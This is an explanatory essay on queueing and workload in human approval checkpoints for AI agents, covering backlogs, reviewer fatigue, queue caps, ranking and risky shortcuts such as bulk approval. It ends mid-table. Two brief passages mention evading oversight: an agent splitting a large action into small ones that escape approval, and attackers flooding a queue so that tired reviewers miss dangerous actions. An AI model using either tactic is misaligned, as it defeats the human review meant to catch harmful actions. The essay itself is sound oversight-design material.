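An approver who takes four minutes on average to review a proposal can review 15 an hour. If 12 arrive each hour, utilisation is 12 ÷ 15 = 80%, and the approver has nothing to review for a fifth of the time.

If a proposal arrived exactly every five minutes and every review took exactly four, no proposal would wait. Real arrivals are irregular, so three proposals may arrive within a minute, followed by none for a quarter of an hour. The second and third then have to wait while the approver reviews the ones before them, and the approver can't use the quiet time to review proposals that don't exist yet.

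In the simplest model of a random queue, the average time from arrival to decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where *λ* is the arrival rate and *μ* the review capacity. At 12 proposals an hour, *W* is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes: 16 of waiting and four of review. At 14.25 an hour, utilisation is 95% and *W* is 80 minutes. The number of proposals has risen by 19%, but each now takes four times as long.

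This is because *μ* − *λ* is the approver's spare capacity for clearing a backlog. If six extra proposals arrive together, an approver with spare capacity for three an hour needs about two hours to catch up. An approver with spare capacity for only 0.75 an hour needs about eight hours, and another cluster will probably arrive before then.

In the same model, one proposal in twenty takes more than three times the average, or over an hour at 12 arrivals an hour and over four hours at 14.25. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents, gives the example of a purchase order above €50,000 that waits ten minutes for a manager before the software refuses it. If decisions took 20 minutes on average, about 60% of such orders would still be undecided after ten. The real share would be somewhat lower, because orders that time out leave the queue. An organisation should therefore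 estimate how many proposals will miss their deadline, as well as the average delay.

Little's law connects the delay to the length of the queue:

$$L = \lambda W$$

*L* is the average number of proposals in the system, including any under review. If 12 proposals arrive an hour and each spends an average of 20 minutes in the system, *L* is 12 × 1/3 = 4. At 14.25 an hour and 80 minutes each, it is 19. The law works because, as Little (2011) points out in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, a proposal in the queue is also accumulating waiting time. Four proposals in the system for an hour accumulate four hours in total, which is 20 minutes for each of the 12 that arrive in that hour. An organisation that knows its arrival rate and *L* can therefore calculate the average delay without timing individual proposals.

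The figures of 20 and 80 minutes need stronger assumptions than Little's law does. *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, Green's chapter on hospital queues, lists three about arrivals: they come one at a time, independently of each other, and at the same average rate at all hours. The model also assumes that the approver is always available and that most reviews are short while a few are long. The model's waiting times are long-run averages, and at 95% utilisation a queue that started empty would need days of continuous operation to approach 80 minutes.

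Variation in review time matters even if the average stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the wait before review begins:

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1 + c^2}{2} \times s$$

where *ρ* is utilisation, *s* the average review time and *c* the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. At 80% utilisation, the wait is 8 minutes if every review takes exactly four. Now suppose nine reviews in ten take two minutes and the tenth takes 22, because the clinician has to phone the patient. The average is still four minutes, but the wait rises to 26.

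Bartolucci and Vivo apply the formula to tasks that a team can do by hand or with AI drafts. A task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes 51 minutes on average, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that reviewers miss and that later takes more than two hours to repair. When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, because the time it saves then matters more than the occasional long repair. The figures are illustrative, but they are a good reason to count the repair of missed errors as part of the approvers' workload.

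### When a night's work arrives at once

Agents that run overnight violate Green's assumption of a constant arrival rate. Suppose 120 proposals are ready at 06:00, when two approvers start work, and each approver spends four minutes per proposal. Together they clear 30 an hour, so the last proposal gets its decision at 10:00, four hours later. The average wait for a decision is 122 minutes.

Average utilisation does not show this delay. The two approvers could review 240 proposals in an eight-hour shift, so the 120 they receive take up only 50% of their capacity. If the 120 arrived at random throughout the shift, the simple model would predict an average of about five minutes from arrival to decision. An organisation that planned from the daily average would underestimate the delay by a factor of more than 20.

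Little's law still holds here, because it is exact for any period that starts and ends with an empty queue, however uneven the arrivals. An average of 61 proposals are in the system between 06:00 and 10:00, but the 24-hour average is only ten, so a monthly report that gives only the 24-hour average can make the morning queue look harmless.

Green describes the same problem in a 12-bed intensive care unit, where admissions averaged 1.44 on Sundays and 4.40 on Fridays. The weekly average gives a 39% chance that a patient has to wait for a bed, which is misleading because the waits are concentrated on the busy days. Green recommends a simulation for such cases. The plant or clinic could run one in a spreadsheet with a row for each ten minutes of the morning.

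Changing when people work can reduce delays without adding hours. Four approvers who review proposals from 06:00 to 08:00 work the same eight hours in total as two who review from 06:00 to 10:00, but they halve the average delay to 62 minutes. A New York emergency department described in Green's chapter made similar changes, moving one doctor from the night shift to the afternoon and starting a noon shift at 10:00 instead. Average delays fell, as did the share of patients who left before seeing a doctor.

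### Several checkpoints in one run

Delays add up when a run has to stop more than once. If a run has five checkpoints in sequence and each takes 40 minutes from request to decision, the run loses 200 minutes. If it reaches the first one at 02:00 and the approver arrives at 06:00, it loses another four hours. The approver can't handle all five requests at 06:00 because the run hasn't reached the other four checkpoints.

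Moving the checkpoints to the end of the plan avoids most of this delay. The agent prepares all five actions and submits them together for approval before carrying any out. Suppose 36 of the 40 minutes at each checkpoint are waiting and four are review. The run then waits 36 minutes once and needs 20 minutes of review, for a total of 56 minutes. The approver still makes five separate decisions and spends as long on each.

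This works only if the agent can prepare the later steps without seeing the results of the earlier ones. The plant agent can draft the cleaning order, the list of gaskets and the contractor's booking together, but it can't choose a second feed cut until it has seen how the cooling valve responds to the first. The agent may also have to redo steps that depended on a rejected action. If the approver rejects one action in ten, at least one of the five will be rejected in 41% of runs. Computer time is usually cheap enough that preparing the steps together is still worthwhile.

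When checkpoints have to stay in sequence, the agent can do independent work while it waits. For example, the plant agent could review a different reactor while the feed cut is in the queue. If the agent has 150 minutes of such work to do during the 200 minutes of waiting, the run finishes 50 minutes later than it would without checkpoints. This work must not change anything that the pending proposal relies on.

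### Shortening the queue

The next table shows the average time from a proposal's arrival to its decision after one change to the earlier case of a single approver who receives 14.25 proposals an hour at random times. The times are calculated with the formulas above and, for several approvers, Green's formula.

| Change | Average time |
|---|---|
| None | 80 minutes |
| Every review takes exactly four minutes | 42 minutes |
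| Automated checks reject one proposal in ten | 28 minutes |
| The average review takes three minutes | 10 minutes |
| The agent sends half as many proposals | 8 minutes |
| A second approver shares the queue | 5 minutes |

Small changes have large effects on this queue because it is so close to capacity. In the morning batch, by contrast, if automated checks rejected one in ten of the 120 proposals, the approvers would finish only 24 minutes earlier, at 09:36 instead of 10:00.

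Rejecting bad proposals before they reach a person is one of the safest ways to save time, as long as the checks seldom reject good ones. Better preparation also shortens reviews. *Intelligent data governance and quality control for chest Bi syndrome/coronary heart disease* reports that automated checks cut the time staff needed to check a medical record from 12.5 to 5.1 minutes, and that staff went from checking 28.5 records a day to 73. *Longitudinal evaluation of workflow optimization in radiotherapy* found that the median time for preparing and carrying out the clinical review fell from 0.78 to 0.20 days (about 19 to 5 hours). The department had introduced automatic notifications as well as automated plan checks, so part of the improvement may have come from telling people that a plan was ready.

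Approvers can also shorten the queue by reading less carefully, which would improve the queue statistics just as much. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is the reviewer's rational response to congestion, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the queue grows. The reviewer used to pass drafts unread if their chance of error was below 11%, but now passes them unread if it is below 33%. An organisation that speeds up its reviews therefore needs to measure the catch rate with seeded errors before and after the change.

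An agent that knows the rules can avoid proposals that will fail. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, an agent that plans this way and halves its requests can help more than extra staff. The table shows that this isn't always true of delay, since adding a second approver cuts it to five minutes, while halving the requests cuts it only to eight. For a team of ten, however, halving the requests would help far more than adding an eleventh approver. Fewer requests also save labour in both cases. Besanson gives no measurements of how much such planning reduces requests. The organisation would also have to check that the agent hasn't reduced them by splitting one large action into small ones that need no approval.

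Staggering the runs shortens the average wait without making the approvers any faster. If the 120 proposals arrive in four groups of 30, at 06:00, 07:00, 08:00 and 09:00, the average time from arrival to decision falls from 122 minutes to 32, but the last decision still comes at 10:00. The main benefit is fresher evidence, since a proposal prepared at 08:45 from the latest readings is less likely to fail revalidation than one prepared at 02:00. Urgent proposals should go in the first group.

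Pooling approvers helps because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. Two approvers who each receive 12 proposals an hour in separate queues decide a proposal an average of 20 minutes after it arrives. If they share one queue of 24 an hour, the average falls to 11 minutes, and with ten approvers sharing a queue at the same 80% utilisation, it is about five minutes. According to Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021), this advantage is well established for cases where the servers and the jobs are identical and the jobs can't decide whether to join the queue.

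Approvers are seldom interchangeable, because a supervisor from another unit has to work out what a colleague would already know about the reactor. In the example with two approvers, the advantage of pooling disappears if unfamiliar cases add 25 seconds to the average four-minute review. People may also work differently when they share a queue. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used records from an emergency department between 2007 and 2010 and found that waits were 9% shorter and stays 17% shorter when each doctor had a separate queue than when doctors shared one. Pooling therefore makes most sense among approvers who know the same equipment or patients, and the organisation should check whether it slows reviews.

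Grouping similar proposals saves the approver from switching between subjects, but software should do the grouping. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) examines the order in which doctors read scans, using 2.4 million radiological diagnoses. Doctors were more productive when similar cases happened to arrive together, but less productive when they picked out similar cases themselves, apparently because choosing took more time than the repetition saved. Picking the quickest cases first was especially bad for productivity.

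Research at West Virginia University supports this. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that one cause of hospital delays is a platform on which radiologists working from home choose scans from a shared list. The clinic's software could group all the lisinopril renewals after any requests with an early deadline and open them one at a time. The clinician would then compare similar doses and kidney results in succession, which might make an unusual one easier to notice. But a long run of nearly identical requests could encourage automatic clicking, so this is another change to test with seeded errors.

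### Showing people only the exceptions

A bigger saving comes from releasing proposals that pass set rules and sending only the rest to a person, as hospital laboratories do with about three-quarters of their results. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the arithmetic:

$$\rho = \frac{\lambda r}{k\mu}$$

where *r* is the share of cases referred to people and *k* the number of reviewers. If the rules referred 30% of the 120 morning proposals, two approvers would have 36 to review and would finish at 07:12.

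The same design can adjust *r* to the reviewers' capacity. When they are busy, the system allows a higher error rate and refers fewer cases. This keeps the queue short, but the amount of unreviewed risk then depends on staffing. For consequential actions, the organisation should base the allowed error rate on the possible harm, and either accept the delay or find more approvers.

Medicines manufacturers call this method review by exception. A factory keeps a record of every step in making a batch, and traditionally the quality staff read all of it before releasing the product. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Review by Exception*, ISPE defines review by exception as screening the data so that approvers see only critical exceptions, such as a temperature outside its specification. *Case Study 7 Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records*, by Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz,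 explains that nobody normally reviews the rest of the record, on the reasoning that a process within its specifications needs no special review.

The most detailed figures come from one large biopharmaceutical manufacturer that uses Emerson's software. Cook, a product manager at Emerson, reports in an article for the International Society of Automation that the manufacturer now releases 50–60% of batches automatically as soon as they are complete, and that the average time to release fell from four weeks to six hours. Reports used to run to hundreds of pages, and staff could spend 15 minutes or more logging a single exception. The software now logs each exception and alerts the team within ten minutes.

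Automatic release can't explain most of that improvement. If the other 40–50% of batches still took four weeks, the average would be between 11 and 14 days. An average of six hours means the held batches must take only about 12 to 15 hours. The larger gain seems to come from dealing with exceptions while production continues, so that few remain open at the end. Early alerts also exposed a faulty salt feeder that had forced operators to work a valve by hand, which created more than 150 exceptions each time they prepared a buffer solution. The plant changed the feeder, and the exceptions no longer needed review.

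Little's law explains why the company also saved millions of dollars in stock. A plant that finishes five batches a week and takes four weeks to release each one has 20 batches waiting. If each release takes six hours, fewer than one batch is waiting on average. Chalk also warns in *Streamlining Batch Record Review and Approval* that slow batch record reviews leave a plant with too much work in progress.

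Cook's account covers a single unnamed company, and Emerson benefits from a good result. Cook also doesn't report whether the software released any batch that a full review would have stopped. Even if it released none, an agent's proposals are harder to screen than batch records. A medicines plant repeats a validated process, so a departure from it is easy to define. The agent's proposals differ from night to night, and a renewal can satisfy every rule while leaving out the hospital letter that matters. The FDA's position on AI agents may also rule out automatic release in a medicines plant's quality work.

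The plant could use one part of the approach and still have the supervisor decide on every proposal. The plant agent could send each proposal as soon as it is ready, and if an operator is on duty elsewhere on the site at 02:00, that person could supply missing facts before the supervisor arrives. Fewer proposals would then need a phone call before the supervisor decides.

### What review costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide for managers, puts human oversight at 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) at 20–25%. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites the oversight figure.

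The figure applies only to one kind of task in one industry, and it leaves out fixed costs such as cloud services and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight's share of the total must be smaller. McKinsey attributes its cost estimates to its own analysis but doesn't publish the method or the number of banks. It also notes that tasks such as writing code have significant token costs.

Review's share of the combined cost of the model and the approver can vary widely, as a rough calculation shows. McKinsey gives the price of GPT-5.5 in July 2026 as about $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. If an agent reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 to prepare one proposal, the model costs $1.30. An approver paid $60 an hour who spends four minutes on the proposal costs $4, about 75% of the total. If a coding agent reads four million tokens and writes 100,000, the model costs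 $23, and the same four-minute review is only about 15% of the total.

McKinsey expects people to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers, and it advises companies to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify reviews. That is sensible if the catch rate doesn't fall. Review isn't necessarily wasteful when it makes up a high share of costs, since that share would also rise if tokens became cheaper and nothing else changed.

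McKinsey's breakdown also leaves out the cost of delay, which can be larger than the cost of the reviewer's time. In the earlier plant example, getting the decision one hour sooner would save €30, twice the cost of the supervisor's time.

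## What to do when approvals arrive faster than people can clear them

Two approvers who spend four minutes on each proposal can together review 240 in an eight-hour day. If agents send them 300 a day, utilisation is 300 ÷ 240 = 125%, and the queue grows by 60 a day. After five days, 300 proposals are waiting. Approvers at 95% utilisation eventually clear a backlog, but at 125% it keeps growing until someone reduces the number of proposals or adds approvers.

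### How a backlog grows and shrinks

If *λ* proposals arrive each day and approvers can review *μ*, the backlog after *t* days is

$$B = (\lambda - \mu)\,t$$

If capacity then rises to *μ*′, clearing the backlog takes

$$\frac{B}{\mu' - \lambda}$$

days. A third approver would raise capacity from 240 to 360, which is 60 more than arrive, so the 300 waiting proposals would take five more days to clear. If the organisation waits ten days before it adds the third approver, the backlog is 600 and takes ten days to clear. The third approver also has to stay afterwards, unless arrivals have fallen in the meantime, or the queue will start growing again.

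Cutting arrivals to 240 a day would stop the queue from growing but leave the 300 old proposals in it. Two approvers could clear those in five days only if arrivals fell to 180 a day.

A backlog can also create more work. The 300 waiting proposals would take ten hours to review, so a new one at the back of the queue won't get a decision until the next working day. By then, the facts it relies on may have changed. If one in ten of the 240 proposals approvers clear each day fails revalidation and the agent resubmits it, another 24 arrive daily, and the queue grows by 84 a day instead of 60.

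### Signs of overload

The age of the oldest proposal is usually a better warning than the number of proposals waiting. A queue of 100 is normal at 06:00 if the agents work overnight, but a proposal still waiting from the day before yesterday suggests that approvers are falling behind.

Neither figure is enough to detect an overload if proposals expire. If they expired after one working day, the queue in the example would stop growing, because about 60 proposals a day would expire unread, and nothing in it would be more than a day old. The overload would show up only in the number of expired proposals.

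A queue can also be short because reviewers are rushing. Two reviewers have 960 minutes a day between them, so they can clear all 300 proposals if they cut the average review from 4 minutes to 3.2. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tracking review time and approvals per hour along with the age of the queue. They warn that reviewers can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before a serious error gets through.

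Records from one software company show how misleading the usual figures can be. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to code that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect, much like a proposal at a checkpoint.

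By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Combined with the higher volume, this meant that about nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

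At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took more than about 66 hours from start to finish, and this figure fell in early 2026. But among pull requests that a person had commented on, one in ten still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the increase. The overall figure improved because the company had routed more work away from careful review, mostly to automated reviewers, and not because careful review had become faster.

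It is unclear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they also point out that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that the company was an unusually favourable place to introduce AI. A clinic that let a third of its prescriptions skip human review would be taking a much greater risk than a software company, which can usually reverse a bad code change.

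### How many reviews a person can do well

The figure of 240 a day holds only if approvers are as careful with the last proposal as with the first. People may catch fewer errors as a session goes on, as the testers of Claude Code did. A tired approver can therefore keep clearing proposals at full speed after their reviews have stopped being useful.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or to forbid altogether. A language model gave each action a risk score, the riskier ones went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest went ahead. The chance that the reviewer caught a dangerous action at review number $\ell$ was

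$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where *C* is the number of careful reviews the person can do. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Careful reviews (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
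|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, a reviewer with capacity for 25 careful reviews let more danger through when sent every action than when sent 64% of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation can't show where a real reviewer's limit is. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, unlike real ones.

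The same caution applies to Turan's finding that reviewers only moderately agree on which actions are risky. The agreement score was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. But a language model played all three "reviewers", one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so the score is weak evidence of how often two shift supervisors would disagree.

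In this model, sending the reviewer more actions does harm because harmless ones come between the dangerous ones and use up the careful reviews. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding the others at the end could only help, since even when tired, the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Software can sort an overnight queue this way before the approvers arrive, but a coding agent that needs an immediate answer can't wait for its requests to be sorted. The model also assumes that any action the reviewer doesn't see goes ahead, whereas at a checkpoint it would wait.

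Attackers could exploit fatigue by deliberately flooding a queue with harmless requests.

Control rooms have long had limits on a similar kind of load. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Over longer periods, it treats about 12 an hour as the most one operator can manage. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to HSE's investigation.

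A clinician who clears 40 renewals in 20 minutes averages 20 every 10 minutes, twice the rate of an alarm flood. The comparison is rough. An alarm interrupts other work and may need a response within minutes, while the clinician can choose when to open a renewal. But a renewal takes longer to read than a familiar alarm, which an operator may recognise at a glance.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. An organisation could find its own limits by seeding errors in the queue and comparing the catch rate at the start of a shift with the rate after 30, 60 and 90 reviews. If reviewers catch enough errors to justify the halts in their first 60 reviews but not after that, two reviewers can properly review 120 requests a day, and a queue that receives 240 is badly overloaded.

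### Clearing the backlog

The organisation should first stop or slow new runs, or new proposals will keep replacing the ones that approvers clear. The plant could pause the agents that propose small energy savings but keep the run that starts when the cooling valve reaches 90% open. Pausing a run before it starts is better than letting it prepare a proposal that waits two days, because the later run will use fresher evidence. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the authority to pause a workflow themselves. Then an approver who notices the overload at 07:00 doesn't have to find a manager first.

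Slowing the agent helps less at the clinic, because patients still need their tablets and will phone if the agent doesn't process their requests. The clinic could have the agent postpone renewals for patients with more than two weeks of tablets left, which would spread the work out but not remove it.

Anthropic used its model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for finding security flaws in important software with AI. The maintainers of such projects are often volunteers, and in May 2026 some asked the company to send its reports more slowly so that they had time to write fixes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average.

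After slowing new runs, the organisation should remove duplicate and outdated proposals. If the plant agent has proposed a feed cut every night for five nights, only the latest version needs a decision. Software can also revalidate the whole queue, including proposals nobody has approved yet, and cancel any whose facts have changed. It can do both without a person's approval because cancelling a proposal doesn't carry out any action. It must still alert someone if the patient or the plant needs the cancelled action. The rule for duplicates has to be precise, because two renewals for the same patient may be for different drugs.

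Glasswing's public ledger gives an idea of how much this step can remove. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the ledger contained 7,349 findings on 2 November. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the list. Of the remaining 5,276, Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed, reported 4,866 more to maintainers and not yet reported 193.

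The rest of the backlog was much larger. Anthropic had 37,966 findings in total and said in October that it was short of people to validate them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the analysis behind the magazine's article, counts nearly 12,000 new findings since September but only 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Writing a fix also takes far longer than approving a proposal, so the figures can't predict the size of an approval queue.

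The episode does show the risk of passing an unchecked queue to someone else. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. It also released a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's queue got shorter, but some of the checking moved to Stenberg.

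Once the duplicates are gone, software should rank what remains so that approvers spend their time where delay does the most harm. The organisation can then add approvers, provided they have the authority and knowledge to judge the proposals. Training a new approver may reduce capacity at first. If one of the two approvers spends two hours a day training a third, the team loses 30 reviews a day until the third can work alone. The organisation should therefore train substitutes before it needs them. Overtime requires no training, but it adds hours at the end of the day, when people are most tired.

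Paused runs should restart gradually. The next table continues the example from day 5, assuming that all of a day's proposals are ready by 06:00, one in five old proposals is a duplicate or out of date, and a trained third approver is available from day 8.

| Day | New proposals | Removed by software | Decided | Waiting in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 0 | 240 | 300 |
| 6 | 150 | 60 | 240 | 150 |
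| 7 | 150 | 0 | 240 | 60 |
| 8 | 200 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| 9 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

If the organisation had restarted everything on day 8, the approvers would have had exactly 360 proposals to review, with no time to spare for a difficult one. The table also leaves out the effect of the agents making 450 fewer proposals than usual between days 6 and 9. The plant may never need the missing ones, because its agent will look for energy savings again the next night, but the clinic would have to catch up on any renewals it had postponed.

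### Capping the queue

An organisation can prevent most of this with a limit on the number of waiting proposals. Little's law provides the figure. If approvers clear 30 proposals an hour and each proposal is valid for 8 hours, the longest useful queue is

$$L = \lambda W = 30 \times 8 = 240$$

A proposal that joins the queue behind 240 others will expire before anyone reads it, so the harness should cap the queue at 240. Runs already under way will keep adding proposals, so the harness has to leave room for them. If they are likely to produce 40 proposals, it should stop starting runs that would add to the queue once 200 are waiting.

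The cap has to be lower if the action itself takes time. If the executor needs an hour after approval, only seven hours are left for the decision, and the cap falls to 210. The cap also depends on when people work, so 240 applies only if a full shift is about to begin. At noon, approvers who leave at 14:00 can clear only 60 more proposals that day. The 61st may be valid until 20:00, but nobody will be there to approve it after 14:00.

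Proposals with different lifetimes need different caps. If a setpoint change is valid for one hour, no more than 30 can wait at a time, even if approvers review them first. Emergencies should bypass the cap and go by phone to whoever is on call.

It helps to restart runs at a lower queue length than the one that stopped them, such as 120 waiting proposals instead of 240. With a single limit, the harness would start a run every time an approver cleared a proposal, and the queue would stay almost full.

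A cap doesn't add review capacity. If the agents could produce 300 useful proposals a day and approvers can review 240, 60 still go undecided. But approvers no longer waste time on proposals that are about to expire, and managers can see how much work the agents are not doing, which helps them decide whether to pay for another approver.

### Ranking the proposals that remain

The order of reviews should depend on how long each one takes as well as how much each delay costs. Suppose the plant's supervisor has two proposals waiting. Delaying the feed cut costs €30 an hour, and reviewing it takes ten minutes. Delaying the restart of a compressor costs €60 an hour, but reviewing it takes 30 minutes. Starting with the compressor delays the feed cut by an extra 30 minutes, which costs €15. Starting with the feed cut delays the compressor by an extra ten minutes, which costs €10. The feed cut should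 therefore go first, even though its delay costs half as much per hour.

In general, let *c* be the cost of delay per hour and *t* the review time. Reviewing A before B makes B wait for *t*<sub>A</sub>, at a cost proportional to *c*<sub>B</sub>*t*<sub>A</sub>. The opposite order costs *c*<sub>A</sub>*t*<sub>B</sub>. A should therefore go first when

$$\frac{c_A}{t_A} > \frac{c_B}{t_B}$$

The feed cut scores 30 ÷ 10 = 3 and the compressor 60 ÷ 30 = 2. Swapping two neighbouring requests doesn't change how long the others wait, so repeating this comparison gives the cheapest order for the whole queue.

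The costs should come from a table that the plant's operators agree on for each type of action. If agents estimated the costs themselves, one that overrated the urgency of its own work would always be at the front of the queue. Software should also choose the order in which people review requests, because radiologists who picked their own cases lost time by doing so.

The rule assumes that every hour of delay does the same harm, which is wrong when there is a deadline. Delaying a lisinopril renewal does almost no harm while the patient has plenty of tablets, but the harm rises suddenly once it is too late for the pharmacy to prepare more before the tablets run out. A ranking by current harm per hour would leave the renewal at the bottom of the queue until then.

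This is why the clinic sorts its renewals by deadline, earliest first. If one clinician has all the requests at the start and some order would meet every deadline, sorting by deadline will too. It works badly when some deadlines can no longer be met. Suppose that at 08:00 one renewal needs 30 minutes of checking and is due at 08:20, while four others need five minutes each and are due at 08:25. If the clinician starts with the earliest deadline, all five will be late. The clinician should pass the long one to a colleague at once and finish the other four by 08:20.

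When a queue contains both kinds of proposal, the simplest arrangement is to review anything due that day at the start of the shift, then rank the rest by cost of delay per minute of review. If the overload continues, the lowest-ranked proposals will never get a decision. The organisation should cancel them and tell the people who need the action, so they don't keep waiting.

### Shortcuts under pressure

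Letting proposals go ahead when their time runs out would empty the queue, but in the example it would release 60 unread proposals a day. If one in two hundred is wrong and a wrong one costs $20,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a day. The actual loss could be higher, because approvers who are short of time may put off the most complicated proposals, which would then go ahead without review.

Bulk approval has a similar effect but leaves a record that someone approved each action. With the same figures, approving all 300 waiting proposals with one click would let through an average of 1.5 wrong ones, for an expected loss of $30,000. Reviewing them properly would cost $6,000 at the earlier figure of $20 per halt, and approvers who catch 60% of errors would prevent $18,000 of the loss. If the organisation can't review the proposals, cancelling the batch and running the agents again is usually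 safer than approving it.

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-known example of bulk sign-off. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Spending four minutes on each of 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours instead of 100.

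Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they decided only who would pay. Cigna adopted PxDx, which was not an AI agent, to save money rather than to clear a backlog. Reviewing a low-cost claim cost more than paying it, so Cigna had paid such claims without review until PxDx made them cheap to deny. The former executive who led PxDx's development told ProPublica that checking each denial by hand would have required many more doctors.

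Pressure for speed can also weaken reviews that doctors do one at a time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on cases. Debby Day, one of those doctors, was catching errors such as the wrong name or body part, and said managers told her to work faster. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. The mistake would almost certainly have led to a denial, but Day corrected it.

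Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, Courthouse News reported. Three plaintiffs can argue that Cigna breached its duties to members of its health plans, and two of them can also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law, according to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025). The judge found no genuine dispute that three other plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions broke federal benefits law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

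On 30 October 2026, the patients' lawyers asked the court to expand the case to a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The 2025 decision allowed the remaining claims to go ahead but did not find that Cigna had done anything unlawful.

Raising the threshold for review is easier to justify than the other shortcuts, because a backlog makes each halt more expensive. In the earlier example, a halt prevents $60 of losses on average and costs $20, of which $15 is for delay. If a backlog makes the wait four times as long, the halt costs $65, more than the losses it prevents on average. Turan's simulation also supports a higher threshold, since sending fewer actions to an overloaded reviewer let less danger through.

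Even so, a manager who faces 300 waiting proposals is poorly placed to choose a new threshold, because the backlog is easier to see than the errors a higher threshold would let through. If the threshold rises during every busy week and nobody lowers it afterwards, most actions will eventually go ahead without review. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and monitoring what people no longer check. The plant could agree during a quiet month that, when the oldest proposal is more than six hours old, orders for spare parts under €200 may go ahead without review for up to three days. Someone would then check a sample of those orders, and the old threshold would return automatically on the fourth day. Setpoint changes and prescriptions would not be exempt, however long the queue became.

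## Deciding when a checkpoint can be relaxed or removed

If the plant lets small orders for spare parts go ahead without review for three busy days and nothing goes wrong, the manager may want to make the exemption permanent. Three days without a problem are weak evidence that the exemption is safe. But if the plant never relaxes a checkpoint, its supervisors will keep reviewing actions that no longer need it. The plant has to decide how much evidence would be enough to end the review, and what would make it start reviewing again.

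### Between full approval and none

| Arrangement | What people do | Evidence needed first | What should bring back stricter review |
|---|---|---|---|
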